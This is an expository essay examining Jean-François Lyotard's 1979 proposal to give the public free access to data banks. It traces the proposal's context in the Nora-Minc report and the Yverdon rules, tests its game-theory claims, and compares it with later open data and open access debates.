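# Jean-François Lyotard's call for free public access to memory and data banks

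## The 1979 report and the question of who controls computerized knowledge

*The Postmodern Condition* (1979) is a short book by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard about what happens to knowledge in highly developed societies once computers store and distribute it. In the last paragraph, Lyotard describes two possible futures. Computers could be used to run society by efficiency alone, which he thinks would bring terror (his word for getting one's way by shutting people out of a discussion, or threatening to). Or they could supply information to groups debating the rules they live under. He thinks the way to reach the better future is simple in principle: "give the public free access to the memory and data banks."

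In the 1970s, "data bank" meant a computerized store of information that people could search remotely through a terminal and a communications line. Users looked up court rulings, chemical abstracts, census figures or market research. Lyotard also calls libraries "traditional memory banks", so his phrase "memory and data banks" probably includes stored knowledge of every kind.

In 1979 Lyotard was teaching at the University of Paris VIII at Vincennes, which had opened as an experimental centre after the student revolt of 1968. He had spent the 1950s and early 1960s in Socialisme ou Barbarie ("Socialism or Barbarism"), a small revolutionary group that attacked Soviet bureaucracy from the left. He had since broken with Marxism, but in the report he was still interested in who gives orders and who carries them out.

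*La Condition postmoderne: rapport sur le savoir* began as a report on knowledge in the most highly developed societies, which Lyotard wrote at the request of the president of the Conseil des Universités, the Quebec government's council on universities. The council's reasons for wanting the report are less clear. According to the blog Postkiwi, its members wanted a philosophical basis for bringing computers into higher education. Lyotard doesn't mention this purpose, but his chapter on teaching discusses how far terminals and data banks could replace professors. He calls the text an occasional piece and himself "a philosopher, not an expert". His notes cite a television magazine of 17 March 1979, so he was still working on the report that spring. Les Éditions de Minuit in Paris published it as a book the same year, with the president's permission. The University of Minnesota Press published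 the English translation, by Geoff Bennington and Brian Massumi, in 1984.

Lyotard says at the start of the report that the postmodern condition is first of all a condition of knowledge (Krzykawski, 2021). The word "postmodern" in the title can mislead readers who expect a book on architecture or a new style of life.

### Knowledge as a commodity

Lyotard's opening chapters start from the fact that a computer can handle only what somebody has put into its code. He predicts that societies will therefore drop any knowledge that nobody can translate into "quantities of information", and that researchers will choose topics partly by whether a machine can take in the results. Societies would keep a bread recipe, for example, but lose a baker's feel for when the dough has been kneaded enough.

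Knowledge in this form no longer has to be held in anyone's head, a change Lyotard calls exteriorization. An older European ideal, for which he uses the German word *Bildung*, held that learning something forms the person who learns it. A student who looks up the answer at a terminal can use it without being formed in this way. Knowledge that can be separated from a person can also be given a price. Suppliers and users come to treat it as producers and consumers treat any other commodity: "Knowledge is and will be produced in order to be sold". Borrowing a term from Marx, Lyotard adds that knowledge loses its use-value. People stop pursuing it as an end in itself and produce it for exchange.

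The step from storage to sale is the weakest in this chain. People can sell knowledge that is stored outside the knower, but they can also give it away, as public libraries had done for generations. Lyotard describes a tendency toward sale, with some unease, but doesn't argue that sale has to follow. This matters for his proposal because free access to data banks depends on the same separation of knowledge from knower that worries him here.

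Lyotard says the scenario need not be original or even true, and he values it for what it reveals. He still thinks it has a good chance of coming about, and he supports it with figures from the time. Professionals and technicians made up 7.5% of the American workforce in 1950 and 14.2% in 1971. One market report forecast that home terminals would be on sale before 1984, at about $1,400 each.

If knowledge is what makes an economy productive, states and firms will compete for it. Lyotard imagines nation-states fighting over information as they once fought over territory, and later over raw materials and cheap labour. But he also expects the state to weaken. Governments had long treated learning as theirs to organize, but a commercial market in knowledge favours messages that travel fast and are easy to decode, and in such a market the state starts to look like a source of interference.

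### IBM's satellites

Lyotard imagines that IBM, the American computer maker, gets permission to occupy a belt of the earth's orbit and launches satellites there, some to relay communications and others to carry data banks. He asks who will be able to use them and who will decide which channels or data to forbid, questions he reduces to "who will know?" The state might decide, or it might be just "one user among others", in which case a government would use the data banks on the company's terms, like any other customer.

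This example involves two powers, the power to let people read what the data bank holds and the power to decide what it may hold or transmit. Even with free access to every file, the public would still depend on whoever held the second power.

An open network also does not guarantee equal standing. Lyotard compares knowledge with money. In a liberal economy everyone uses the same currency, but some people use it to decide what gets built while others use it to pay their debts. He suggests that knowledge could be divided in the same way. "Investment knowledge" would improve the performance of a project, while "payment knowledge" would keep everybody else fit for work and daily life. Both would travel along the same kind of channel, with some flows reserved for decision makers.

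The satellite was a plausible example. A year earlier, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc 1978) had described IBM's determination to get the American government's permission to launch one. Simon Nora and Alain Minc were finance inspectors, members of an elite corps of the French civil service. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had asked Nora for the report in December 1976. It ran to 901 pages with its annexes, according to *Rapport Nora-Minc*, a catalogue entry by PATSTEC, the French programme for preserving scientific heritage. It still became a bestseller. Nora and Minc coined the word *télématique* ("telematics") for the combination of computers and telecommunications.

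Nora and Minc worried about American dominance, and above all IBM's. They put the company's share of the world computer market at 60 to 70 percent. American firms had supplied 83.5 percent of the computers in use in France in 1975, or 75 percent after allowing for a merger with a French manufacturer. IBM had only customers and a few rivals as long as it just made machines, but they thought that once it ran the networks too, it would take part "in the government of the planet", whether it wanted to or not.

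A few pages of their report deal directly with data banks, which were multiplying in the United States and Canada while France fell far behind. Because French users could query American banks from anywhere for little extra charge, it was tempting not to build any in France. Nora and Minc thought this would be a mistake, and different in kind from importing other products. They argued that information is inseparable from how someone has organized and stored it, and that the stock of information people draw on shapes what they know in the long run. To leave the organizing to American data banks was therefore "to accept a form of cultural alienation". They concluded that "installing data banks is an imperative of national sovereignty" and wanted the government to draw up a national plan, as West Germany had.

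Within France, they wrote, some banks could remain the property of closed professional groups, while others "must be accessible to everyone", because restricting them would upset the balance of power. They gave the banks that support national forecasting and planning as an example. The idea that certain data banks should be open to all was therefore already circulating among senior French officials when Lyotard wrote. His last paragraph drops the distinction between open and closed banks, and mentions no ministry that would decide which ones to close.

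Lyotard knew the report well, citing it or its annexes in nine of his notes and referring readers to its glossary for the definition of a bit, the unit of information. The report also has a counterpart to his two futures. Nora and Minc describe a "nightmare", in which computers make every hierarchy more rigid, and a "dream", in which more information means more culture and so more democracy. They hold that technology alone brings about neither.

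Still, Lyotard says he offers his own version of the scenario "in an entirely different spirit", and this seems fair. Nora and Minc, writing as advisers to a state, ask how France can keep some control over its networks, and they propose an alliance of national telecommunications agencies strong enough to bargain with IBM. Lyotard asks what gives anyone, whether a government or a company, the right to decide what counts as knowledge.

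### Legitimation and efficiency

Lyotard calls this a question of legitimation. A civil law tells some category of citizens to do something, and legitimation is the process that authorizes a legislator to lay it down as a norm. Lyotard extends the idea to science, where a statement must meet certain conditions, such as internal consistency and experimental testing, and someone must have the authority to set them. He treats the political and scientific problems as two sides of a single question: "who decides what knowledge is, and who knows what needs to be decided?" The people who choose what goes into a data bank help decide what counts as knowledge, and access to its contents leaves people better placed to make other decisions.

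To describe how such conditions work, Lyotard uses the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a kind of talk with its own rules about which statements count as valid moves. At a dinner table, "the soup is cold" invites the others to taste it and disagree, while "pass the salt" is a request they can only carry out or not. A guest who keeps interrupting a holiday story to check the dates has misunderstood which game the storyteller is playing. The rules rest on an agreement among the players, which may be unspoken, rather than on any justification within the rules themselves. Changing a rule even slightly creates a different game.

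Lyotard argues that people long justified knowledge with large stories, which he calls grand narratives or metanarratives. In one, which he associates with the French Revolution, knowledge frees humanity. A minister could once use this story to defend a university by saying that education makes a people free. In another, from the German philosophers around the founding of the University of Berlin, the separate sciences all belong to one philosophical system. Lyotard defines "postmodern" as "incredulity toward metanarratives". By the 1970s, in his account, students and governments had stopped asking whether knowledge was true and instead asked what use it was.

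The standard that takes over is performativity, which in Lyotard's book means efficiency, the ratio of output to input. The word has different meanings in gender theory and in the philosophy of language, where J. L. Austin called an utterance "performative" if saying it makes it so. A librarian applies Lyotard's standard by discarding every book that nobody borrowed last year, to raise the number of loans per metre of shelf, without considering whether the books were right about anything.

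Lyotard explains how efficiency comes to pass for a right to decide, starting with the role of money in science. Scientists need expensive instruments to produce proof, so whoever can pay has a better chance of being right. As he puts it, "No money, no proof". Profitable results then bring in more money for research. He sees something similar in politics, where an order looks more just the better its author's chances of carrying it out. Information helps in both cases, because people who know more about a thing can make claims and give orders about it more effectively. He therefore writes that power now grows through the storage and accessibility of data. He does not accept efficiency as a real justification, since it is a technical criterion with no bearing on what is true or just, but he thinks it works as one in practice, with the help of data banks.

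### Who had access

Long before he proposes free public access to the data banks, Lyotard writes on page 14 of the English edition that administrators are handing more and more of the work of regulating society to machines. The central question, he says, is then who will have access to the information these machines must hold if the right decisions are to be made. He answers that access is and will remain "the prerogative of experts of all stripes". In his account, the people who rule are those who make the decisions, and they now include company heads, senior officials and the leaders of the big professional, labour and religious organizations as well as politicians.

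The index to the English edition lists two pages for access to information, 14 and 67, and the passages are in tension. On page 14, Lyotard writes that experts will keep the data to themselves. On page 67, he proposes giving the public access and calls the way to do it simple. Page 14 probably describes where things are heading if nobody intervenes, which would fit his warning that the scenario is not a forecast. Even so, he gives no reason why the decision makers who hold the data banks would open them, when their position depends partly on information that only they can look up. Fredric Jameson, the American critic who wrote the edition's foreword, did not expect any technocratic elite, however benign, to reform a private monopoly of information.

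## How free access is supposed to prevent terror

Lyotard calls for free access in the last paragraph of a chapter called "Legitimation by Paralogy", and he uses the rest of the chapter to explain what the access is for.

1. People can win a dispute without answering the other side. Lyotard defines terror as "the efficiency gained by eliminating, or threatening to eliminate, a player" from a language game. The player goes quiet or gives in because he fears losing his place, although nobody has refuted him. An engineer who drops a safety objection after her manager mentions the coming redundancies has met terror in this sense, however polite the meeting was.

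2. A society that runs on efficiency alone has a motive for terror. Lyotard takes his model from Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who described society as a system that has to simplify in order to act. On Lyotard's reading, administrators can't stop to respect everyone's wishes, so they guide people into wishing for whatever the system has decided. He puts their message as "Adapt your aspirations to our ends—or else."

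3. Scientists have a better way of handling disagreement. Any discussion needs rules about which moves to allow, and Lyotard calls statements of such rules metaprescriptives. A scientist can point one out and ask colleagues to accept a different one, and the only justification she needs is that the change will generate ideas. This kind of move is paralogy. Mathematicians, for example, used to treat smooth curves as normal and jagged ones as oddities. Benoit Mandelbrot proposed the reverse, and his fractals gave them a way to describe clouds and the coast of Brittany.

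4. Society as a whole can't agree on one set of rules, because proving a theorem, giving an order and telling a story are too different. Lyotard therefore rejects the hope of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that people could reach a universal consensus through reasoned argument.

5. Any agreement about rules should therefore be local. The people now taking part make it, and they can cancel it. Lyotard sees temporary contracts already replacing permanent institutions in work, love, family life and politics. He admits that the system favours them because they are cheap and flexible, and he says he isn't offering a "pure" alternative to it.

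6. Groups that argue about their own rules usually lack the information to decide well. Computers could supply it, provided they don't become the instrument of control that Lyotard fears.

7. The public should therefore be free to consult whatever the data banks hold. Everyone in a discussion would then have what game theorists call perfect information, and the discussion would never settle into a stalemate, because the players would be playing for knowledge and there is always more of it.

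In a review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021) calls it fairly standard futurology of about 1980. He likens the ending to that of John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), whose hero opens everyone's secret files to the public. This description fits Lyotard's proposal better than his reasons for it. Many people around 1980 hoped that computers would make the public better informed, but Lyotard makes the stronger claim that open information would help stop people from excluding each other.

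Lyotard used "terror" more broadly elsewhere. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Jean-François Lyotard* traces the idea to his writings on Algeria, where it meant French cultural forms suppressing Algerian culture. Futoshi Hoshino, in *Technophany*'s issue *Lyotard and the 21st Century* (2025), argues that Lyotard used the word both for an instrument of the capitalist system and for a tool of resistance to it. In his argument for free access, Lyotard uses it only in the negative sense.

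### The disputes with Luhmann and Habermas

Despite the charge of terror, Lyotard grants that Luhmann's position has "persuasive force", because people who judge by efficiency don't need myths and have to take responsibility for the rules they use. He also points out that, by this standard, being in need gives nobody a right to help. Administrators relieve hardship only if doing so improves the system's performance, or if neglect would destabilize it.

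But the threat seems to be partly Lyotard's own addition. In the passage he quotes, Luhmann describes legitimation as "an effective learning process, with a minimum of friction". People can learn to want something without anyone threatening them. Lyotard draws on George Orwell's *1984* for the "or else", citing the official who wants his victims to surrender of their own free will. If administrators can change what people want without threats, they commit no terror by Lyotard's definition. Open data banks would do little to prevent this either, since people who already want what the administration wants have little reason to look anything up.

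Lyotard thinks Habermas wrongly assumes that all speakers could agree on rules valid for every language game, and that the purpose of dialogue is consensus. He replies that the games have different kinds of rules, and that scientists treat consensus as a stage in a discussion whose purpose is to find something new. He calls consensus "an outmoded and suspect value", but says that justice is neither. Earlier in the book, in a passage Shalizi quotes, he writes that a true statement is presumed to draw a consensus. The two views are compatible, since chemists can agree on the atomic weight of carbon and go on to debate other questions.

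A more serious difficulty is that Lyotard's alternative has universal rules of its own. Nobody may use threats to force a player out of the game, every agreement must remain open to cancellation, and the public must have access to the data banks. He seems to want these rules to apply everywhere, even to people who never agreed to them. Suppose a village council votes to keep its files closed, in a local decision that it can later reverse. The vote would stand under the principle of local agreement but not under that of free access. Lyotard doesn't say which principle should take priority.

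### Testing the game theory

Lyotard read game theory in the work of Anatol Rapoport, and he quotes Rapoport's remark that the theory is useful "as a generator of ideas". He may therefore not have meant the sentences on page 67 as mathematics, but they use technical terms, so their implications are worth checking.

Players have perfect information if each of them, when moving, knows every earlier move, as in chess but not poker. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. In any finite zero-sum game with two players and perfect information, each player has a best strategy, and if both follow theirs, they always get the same result. In noughts and crosses, for example, neither player can hide anything, and two careful players always draw. Most people give the game up once they realize this.

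A small table of numbers shows this more exactly. One player, Row, chooses a row, and the other, Column, chooses a column. Column then pays Row the number where the row and column meet.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 2 |

Row is sure to get at least 1 if she picks the top row and at least 2 if she picks the bottom. Column might have to pay 4 if he picks left, but never more than 2 if he picks right. So Row picks bottom, Column picks right, and Column pays 2. Neither would gain by switching alone, because Row would get only 1 and Column would pay 4. Mathematicians call this cell a saddle point, and it is a simple case of the "minimax equilibrium" that Lyotard wants discussion to avoid. The payment is still 2 if one player moves first and the other sees the move.

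Perfect information therefore can't keep a discussion open by itself. Lyotard seems to know this, because he adds that the games would also be non-zero-sum. That is a reasonable claim about knowledge, since someone who teaches a neighbour to graft an apple tree still knows how to do it, and both can gain.

But players can get stuck in non-zero-sum games too. Suppose two laboratories are considering a new rule, such as a common format for their records. In each cell of this table, the first number is laboratory A's payoff and the second is B's.

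| | B adopts the new rule | B keeps the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the new rule** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A keeps the old rule** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both laboratories would do best if both adopted the new rule. But if both keep the old one, neither has a reason to switch alone, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Even if each laboratory can study this table and read every file in the other's archive, both may keep the old rule if they have to choose at the same time.

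They would escape if one could move first while the other watched. Once A had adopted the rule, B would get 4 by following and only 2 by holding back, so both would adopt it. Perfect information in the strict sense therefore solves this case. Access to a data bank doesn't provide it, because people can look up only what others have recorded, not what those others are about to decide.

If one of the numbers changes, the laboratories may not adopt the new rule even when they can see each other's moves. Suppose a laboratory that keeps the old rule while the other adopts the new one gets 5 instead of 2, because it can use the other's converted records without paying to convert its own. B would then keep the old rule whatever A did. A can foresee this and keeps the old rule too, so each gets 2, although both know they could have had 4.

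Lyotard's argument depends on his last reason, that "the reserve of knowledge—language's reserve of possible utterances—is inexhaustible". Grammar does allow endlessly many sentences, since anyone can make a sentence longer by adding a clause, but they need not contain endless knowledge. For example, a person could go on forever saying that seven is less than eight, eight is less than nine, and so on, without teaching anyone much.

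An endless choice of moves doesn't stop a game from settling into a fixed outcome either. Suppose two players each write down a number from 0 to 1, and whoever wrote the higher number collects the difference from the other. Two sensible players will both write 1 every time.

Lyotard's claim is more plausible as history. He writes that in science "someone always comes along to disturb the order of 'reason'", and his examples, which include Gödel's theorem, quantum physics and fractals, support this fairly well. They are weaker evidence that someone will do the same at a town meeting that has to vote by a deadline.

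Lyotard could also reply that real players can change the game. Somebody might propose that the two laboratories share the cost of converting their records, a move that a fixed table doesn't include. This is a good reply and fits his interest in people who change the rules. But it fails if the other players stop that person from speaking, which is what terror consists in.

### Who can still shut people out

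Free access removes one way of excluding people. Residents who object to a dam will struggle to make their case if only the engineers have the flood records. Outsiders who can read what the professionals read also sometimes do very good work. In a note, Lyotard quotes the remark that relativity was born in a makeshift "academy" of friends, all of them engineers or amateur philosophers.

But one of his own examples counts against him. He says that scientists have seen colleagues ignore or repress their work, sometimes for decades, because it upset accepted positions too abruptly. The bolder the move, the less likely it is to win even minimal agreement, since it changes the rules on which people had been agreeing. These scientists were held back because their colleagues wouldn't treat what they said as a valid move, not because they lacked data. Colleagues can do this without keeping any files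 secret. Likewise, a funding body can open its whole archive to a researcher and still turn down her grant application.

Lyotard's chapter on education raises a different problem, which is that free access might replace an elite that holds the files with one that is quick at using them. While information is scarce, he says, whoever can get it has the advantage. Once everybody has the same data, the advantage passes to people who can connect facts that others had kept apart. He calls this ability imagination and says that speed is one of its properties. He also thought that institutions were starting to separate two kinds of student. Most would learn established skills through simplified mass channels, while a few "imaginative" minds would work in small groups in "aristocratic egalitarianism". Free access would therefore not make people equal, but it would probably be an improvement, since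 anyone could check the new elite's work against the same data.

On page 52, Lyotard describes perfect information as a condition in which imagination gives some people an advantage in efficiency. On page 67, however, he wants perfect information to save people from the rule of efficiency. The two passages differ in who has access, since he refers to "any expert" in the first and to the public in the second. But the public would then need the training he recommends for students, who have to learn which memory bank to consult and how to phrase a question so that it isn't misunderstood. His closing paragraph doesn't mention this training.

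He also leaves an objection of Luhmann's unanswered. If all messages circulated freely among everyone, people would have so much to take into account that decisions would slow down considerably. The difference between access and circulation partly answers this, since a library can make its books available without sending them to everyone. But readers still need time to find the right book. Lyotard could accept the delay because he doesn't think speed justifies a decision, though a town facing a flood might not be able to.

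His chapter on science seems to conflict with the proposal more directly, because he describes scientists as playing against nature without perfect information. In his example, someone measures the density of air in a smaller and smaller sphere. At a hundredth of a cubic micron, the results vary by about a fifth. At smaller scales, the density is usually zero and very occasionally enormous, and no amount of data would let anyone predict the next result. He also retells a Jorge Luis Borges story about an emperor whose order for a perfectly accurate map of his empire ruins the country, because the whole population has to work on it.

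These passages conflict with page 67 less than they seem to. People could know everything others have recorded and still be unable to predict nature. But a group with open data banks would often have to make decisions without knowing their consequences, and could never expect the banks to be complete.

### What Lyotard said later

Lyotard soon dismissed his earlier work. In a conversation with the philosopher Jacques Derrida, printed in *Le Monde aujourd'hui* in October 1984, he said his book *The Differend* (1983) cancelled everything he had written before it, which he called mere sketches and "rather bad". When Derrida told him he wasn't the best judge, Lyotard said he was probably the worst. *Lyotard's Interviews on Les Immatériaux* (Broeckmann and Meijide Casas, 2024) reprints the exchange.

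Pistelli (2021), in *Jean-François Lyotard, The Postmodern Condition*, repeats a harsher story from Wikipedia, in which Lyotard called the book a parody and the worst he had written, and admitted citing works he hadn't read. The 1984 remark is better evidence, but it applies to all his earlier books, not just this one.

*The Differend* also gives a stronger reason to doubt the proposal. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Jean François Lyotard* (2018), a differend arises between people who share no order within which to discuss what is just or true. Lyotard started from people who denied that the Nazi gas chambers existed and demanded witnesses, even though the Nazis had set out to eliminate every witness and trace. He told Derrida and the broadcaster Thomas Ferenczi that the basic question was how people set the conditions of proof, because a witness who can't meet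 them won't get a hearing. Opening the archives doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can look up a record that the killers destroyed, and a survivor's testimony may still fail a test that someone else designed.

In "Time Today", an essay in *The Inhuman* (1988), Lyotard seems almost to oppose his 1979 view that perfect information would keep discussion open, arguing that complete information closes off the future. He writes that the "generalized accessibility" of the new cultural goods is hardly progress, and he complains of illiteracy, new poverty and media that remodel opinion. He then borrows from the philosopher Leibniz the idea of God as a perfect archivist who keeps all information and so has nothing left to learn. "Complete information means neutralizing more events", he writes, because nobody can experience as an event what they already know. He compares this with exchange,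 where a seller hands over the goods only once the later payment is certain.

Lyotard isn't quite retracting his 1979 proposal, since the essay is about mass culture and control of the future, while the proposal was about letting the public read what data banks already held. He also says the picture he draws from Leibniz is foreign to his own thinking. He still rejects consensus as a model, though he now prefers "genres of discourse" to "language games". But he no longer looks to information for help against the system. He puts what hope he has in thinking and writing that stay open to what nobody has prepared for, and he admits that such resistance won't stop the process.

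Lyotard was more relaxed in interviews about *Les Immatériaux*, the 1985 exhibition he organized at the Centre Pompidou in Paris with the curator Thierry Chaput. When one interviewer suggested that people might be getting too much information, he agreed that the risk was obvious, but said that good information is the answer to a question, so there can never be too much of it. He blamed bad information mainly on media that transmit in one direction under political and economic control. When another interviewer asked about the decision makers in *The Postmodern Condition*, he said the question was still open and that the new technology might bring maximum domination or the reverse.

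Broeckmann and Meijide Casas also reprint a 1986 interview with Pierre Lévy and Eric Braine, in which Lyotard describes human rights as a "right to complexity" and concludes that nobody should forbid the spread of anything, a position close to free access. But he refuses to say what research a society should pay for, because he thinks nobody controls these developments. When the interviewers ask what would happen if someone manufactured identical people, he replies that they have "1984" in their heads and are imagining powers that rule the world. He had quoted the novel himself in 1979 to explain how administrators get people to want what the system needs.

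## What access meant, from municipal files to open data

Lyotard's endnote to his call for free public access, number 231, lists further reading. Much of it is about protecting people from data banks, a subject he leaves out of the call itself.

Lyotard starts with a 1975 French government report on computing and civil liberties (Commission Informatique et libertés, 1975), which he cites under the name of the senior civil servant Bernard Tricot. The report followed a controversy over SAFARI, a plan for a national file of civil-status records that would identify each person by their existing social security number. Vitalis's *Informatique et liberté* explains that this frightened people because, if every ministry used the same number, officials could combine whatever the state held on someone, including school, military, medical, tax and employment records. The administration had also set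 up the file in secret. *Le Monde* took up the story in March 1974, and a decree created the commission that November.

The magistrate Louis Joinet served as the commission's rapporteur, the member who drafts the text. His *Orientaciones principales de la ley francesa relativa a la informática* sets out the main provisions of the law on computer files that France passed in January 1978. The law created a national commission to supervise such files, regulated how information about named individuals was collected and kept, and gave individuals a right to see and correct what a file held about them.

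Lyotard also cites an article by Joinet from March 1979 on the "traps" that computing sets for liberty. One was the use of "social profiles" to manage the population. An administration does this when it uses people's records to sort them into types and then treats each person as the type. For example, a tax office might inspect a builder because builders as a group under-declare, even though it knows nothing against him. A right to correct his file would be little help, because every entry may be accurate. He would need to see and dispute the rule that selects builders for inspection. Lyotard cared a great deal about who makes such rules, but his proposal covers data banks, and this rule might be in an office manual instead.

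The other reading includes two issues of the magazine *Interférences* from 1974 and 1975, on building popular communication networks. They covered topics from pirate radio to computer sabotage, including the role of amateur radio in Quebec during the October 1970 crisis, when separatists kidnapped a diplomat and a minister. For people who run a radio station, access means being able to transmit. In his sentence, Lyotard asks only that the public be able to look things up, though he presumably wanted his debating groups to be able to transmit as well.

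### The rules at Yverdon

The endnote ends with Yverdon, a town in the Swiss canton of Vaud. The municipality had voted to buy a computer, due to start work in 1981, and had adopted rules for it. Lyotard found them in a magazine of 1 March 1979:

- Only the municipal council may decide which data to collect, whom to give them to and on what conditions.
- All citizens have access to all data, on payment.
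- Every citizen may see the entries in their own file, about 50 of them, and correct them. They may complain to the municipal council and, if need be, to the Council of State, the cantonal government.
- Any citizen who asks may learn which data about them the town passes on, and to whom.

These rules are hard to apply together. If all citizens may consult all data, and the data include 50 entries on each of them, then anyone willing to pay can read the neighbours' files. The town may not have meant this, since people would hardly need a separate right to see their own file if every file were open. "All data" may have meant things like budgets and land use. The council could also use its power over conditions to withhold personal entries, but letting the council decide what to withhold would promise citizens much less than access to all data.

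Lyotard copies out the rules without comment, although his own argument gives him a reason to exclude personal files. Terror, in his sense, works by threatening someone's place in a discussion, and people can use personal files to make that threat. A woman who plans to speak against a road scheme may stay at home if its supporters can look up her debts or her son's convictions. Perfect information doesn't require them to see any of this, just as chess players don't need to know each other's medical histories.

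The line between public and private information is harder to draw for people in power. In *Towards a post-digital humanities*, the media theorist Gary Hall (2013) contrasts Mo Mowlam, a British cabinet minister who was able to hide a malignant tumour from the public and the prime minister, with Barack Obama, whose resting heart rate (56 beats a minute), blood pressure and cholesterol were available to anyone. Voters have some claim to health information that bears on a president's fitness for office, but no such claim to a council clerk's.

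By the time Lyotard wrote, France had a law of January 1978 that let people see their own files and another of 17 July 1978 that gave them access to administrative documents. Under these laws, a resident can request a planning report but has no right to see a neighbour's medical file. Lehmans (2018), in *Les réinventions de la démocratie à l'aune de l'ouverture des données*, traces French open data to the July law. Lyotard names neither law in his endnote.

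Access at Yverdon wasn't free of charge, either. Lyotard mentions the fee only in brackets and doesn't say how much it was. He probably saw no conflict with his own wording, because in French he asks that the public have access *librement*, which means "without hindrance", rather than *gratuitement*, the usual word for "at no cost". But a fee can itself be a hindrance. Even a small charge per search would soon stop a tenants' group from comparing the valuations of two thousand flats, though somebody checking a single planning decision would hardly notice it.

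### What the Open Definition adds

As Lyotard reports them, the Yverdon rules let citizens consult data. Later campaigners for open data wanted people to be able to copy the data and work on them. Their standard is the Open Definition, which the essay *Open data and open libraries* explains for librarians. Under this definition, data are open if anyone may use, reuse and redistribute them, with no conditions beyond crediting the source and sharing the results on the same terms. The publisher must supply the whole data set in a form that people can modify and machines can read.

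| | Yverdon | Open Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | All citizens | Anyone, including companies |
| Price | A fee, amount unknown | At most a reasonable cost of reproduction |
| What users may do | Consult the data (Lyotard mentions no right to republish) | Combine, change and republish the data |
| Who decides what to collect | The municipal council | No rule |
| Rights of people on file | To see and correct entries, complain, and learn who receives them | No rule |

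The two differ less over price than they seem to, because a town can charge the cost of copying its data and still satisfy the Definition. It can't bar companies from using the data, even if it gives them away.

The Definition has no rule on collecting data because it only sets out when data count as open, not which data to open. A town can publish a list of its trees as open data and keep its welfare files closed. Lyotard demanded public access to data banks in general, so a government can run a large open data programme and still not meet his demand if it withholds the one file that a group needs for its argument.

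The Definition's terms on reuse come closer to what Lyotard wanted than the Yverdon rules do, because the imaginative people he had in mind need permission to combine data sets. But people also feared that SAFARI would combine files. A list of water use by address and a list of residents by address may each look harmless, but together they can show who has been away from home.

According to *L'horizon d'une culture de la donnée ouverte*, open data are often free of charge but need processing before people can use them. A newspaper with two programmers can do this processing more easily than a residents' association can.

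People also have to find the data. A resident who searches an open archive for "flood" will miss the engineers' reports if somebody filed them under "drainage". In a March 2011 interview, published in English as *Bernard Stiegler on Open Data* (Hui, 2011), the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler says that whoever controls metadata, the data that describe other data, has power over collective memory. His oldest example is a set of clay tablets that described the contents of other tablets. Stiegler thought that ordinary users were taking over the work of producing metadata, as on Wikipedia, although many did so without realizing it, through the cookies in their browsers.

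He also says that some of those in power don't want to give up their data, because their power depends partly on withholding it. Yet he defends some secrecy, to protect private life, avoid wars and leave time for reflection. The Yverdon rules include neither of the last two reasons. Negotiators who have to publish every draft may never risk an offer, and a group debating its own rules might want the same secrecy until it decides.

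### Open access in the service of efficiency

Hall uses Lyotard to question whether openness works against rule by efficiency. He finds Lyotard's standard of performativity in advocates' arguments for open access. John Houghton's 2009 study found open access to be the most cost-effective way of publishing research. The campaigner Peter Suber looked forward to "better metrics", and Alma Swan wrote that open data sets offer more "opportunities for educational and commercial exploitation".

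Hall's clearest example is the Public Library of Science, a publisher of seven open access journals, which began to release figures on the use of each article. The publisher wanted readers to judge articles on their merits rather than by the journal's prestige. Hall thinks the figures also help turn research into what Lyotard called "quantities of information", which academics offer to departments and funders as proof of impact. Once careers depend on such numbers, researchers have a reason to publish as much and as often as they can.

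He makes a similar argument about government data. Liberals want the data open so that people without money or position can take part in making policy, while free-market conservatives want this because it saves taxpayers' money and gives companies something to build on. Britain's Labour government launched a public data site in January 2010. The Conservative-led coalition that replaced it kept using the site and set up an Open Data Institute in 2012.

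In *There Are No Digital Humanities*, Hall extends the suspicion to scholars who study books with computers. Dan Cohen and Fred Gibbs, for example, set out with Google's support to search 1,681,161 titles from nineteenth-century Britain. Hall asks whether humanities departments facing cuts were turning their learning into "deliverables" to prove their value for money. In *Has Critical Theory Run Out of Time for Data-Driven Scholarship?*, he doubts that one of Cohen and Gibbs's results, a rise in titles containing "revolution" around the French Revolution and 1848, supports any argument. But he favours experimenting with such tools, and had already published a book subtitled *The Politics of New Media, or Why We Need Open Access Now*.

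His argument is convincing as far as it goes, but open access can serve other purposes as well as efficiency. A treasury may pay for open journals to save money, and those journals still let a nurse whose hospital has no subscriptions read the trial she needs. Lyotard similarly thought people should welcome temporary contracts because the system didn't wholly control these arrangements.

Hall's argument gives a reason to expect trouble when the two motives diverge, since a government that opens its data to save money may close them again if keeping them open becomes expensive. Obama called openness a touchstone of his presidency, but Hall reports that the American site data.gov later lost most of its funding.

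David Berry, a theorist of digital culture, is harsher in *The Uses of Open Access*. He describes a knowledge economy in which private companies build on free research and public data and make money from them. He takes the British government's Finch report of 2012, which linked access to research with economic growth, as a sign of where policy was heading. He also thinks it odd to accuse universities of keeping knowledge closed when academics have been publishing it for some 350 years.

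Berry quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who calls public access to academic articles a "pseudo-benefit" because most people wouldn't know what to make of them. On this view, open access mainly makes research cheaper for people who already have the skills to use it. Fuller is right that few people will read a paper on protein folding, but far more people have the skills to use research than have a subscription. They include retired engineers, doctors in poor countries and many schoolteachers. Any of them can explain a paper to neighbours who would never open a journal, just as one member of a protest group can explain a flood map to the rest.

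### Influence or resemblance

Open access and open data closely resemble Lyotard's proposal, but accounts of where open data came from give other origins. Lehmans starts from the French law of July 1978. A summary of *Les données de la démocratie* places the beginning of the movement in the sciences and mentions a 2016 law that made openness the norm in France.

*Open data and open libraries* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that knowledge is always provisional, so a society has to let people challenge the facts it relies on. People should therefore be able to check the records, because the records may be wrong. This is a better argument for public access than Lyotard's appeal to game theory, since it doesn't depend on discussion going on for ever. The essay is also more cautious than Lyotard about the results, arguing that a society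 with open data would be hard to close but could still be evil.

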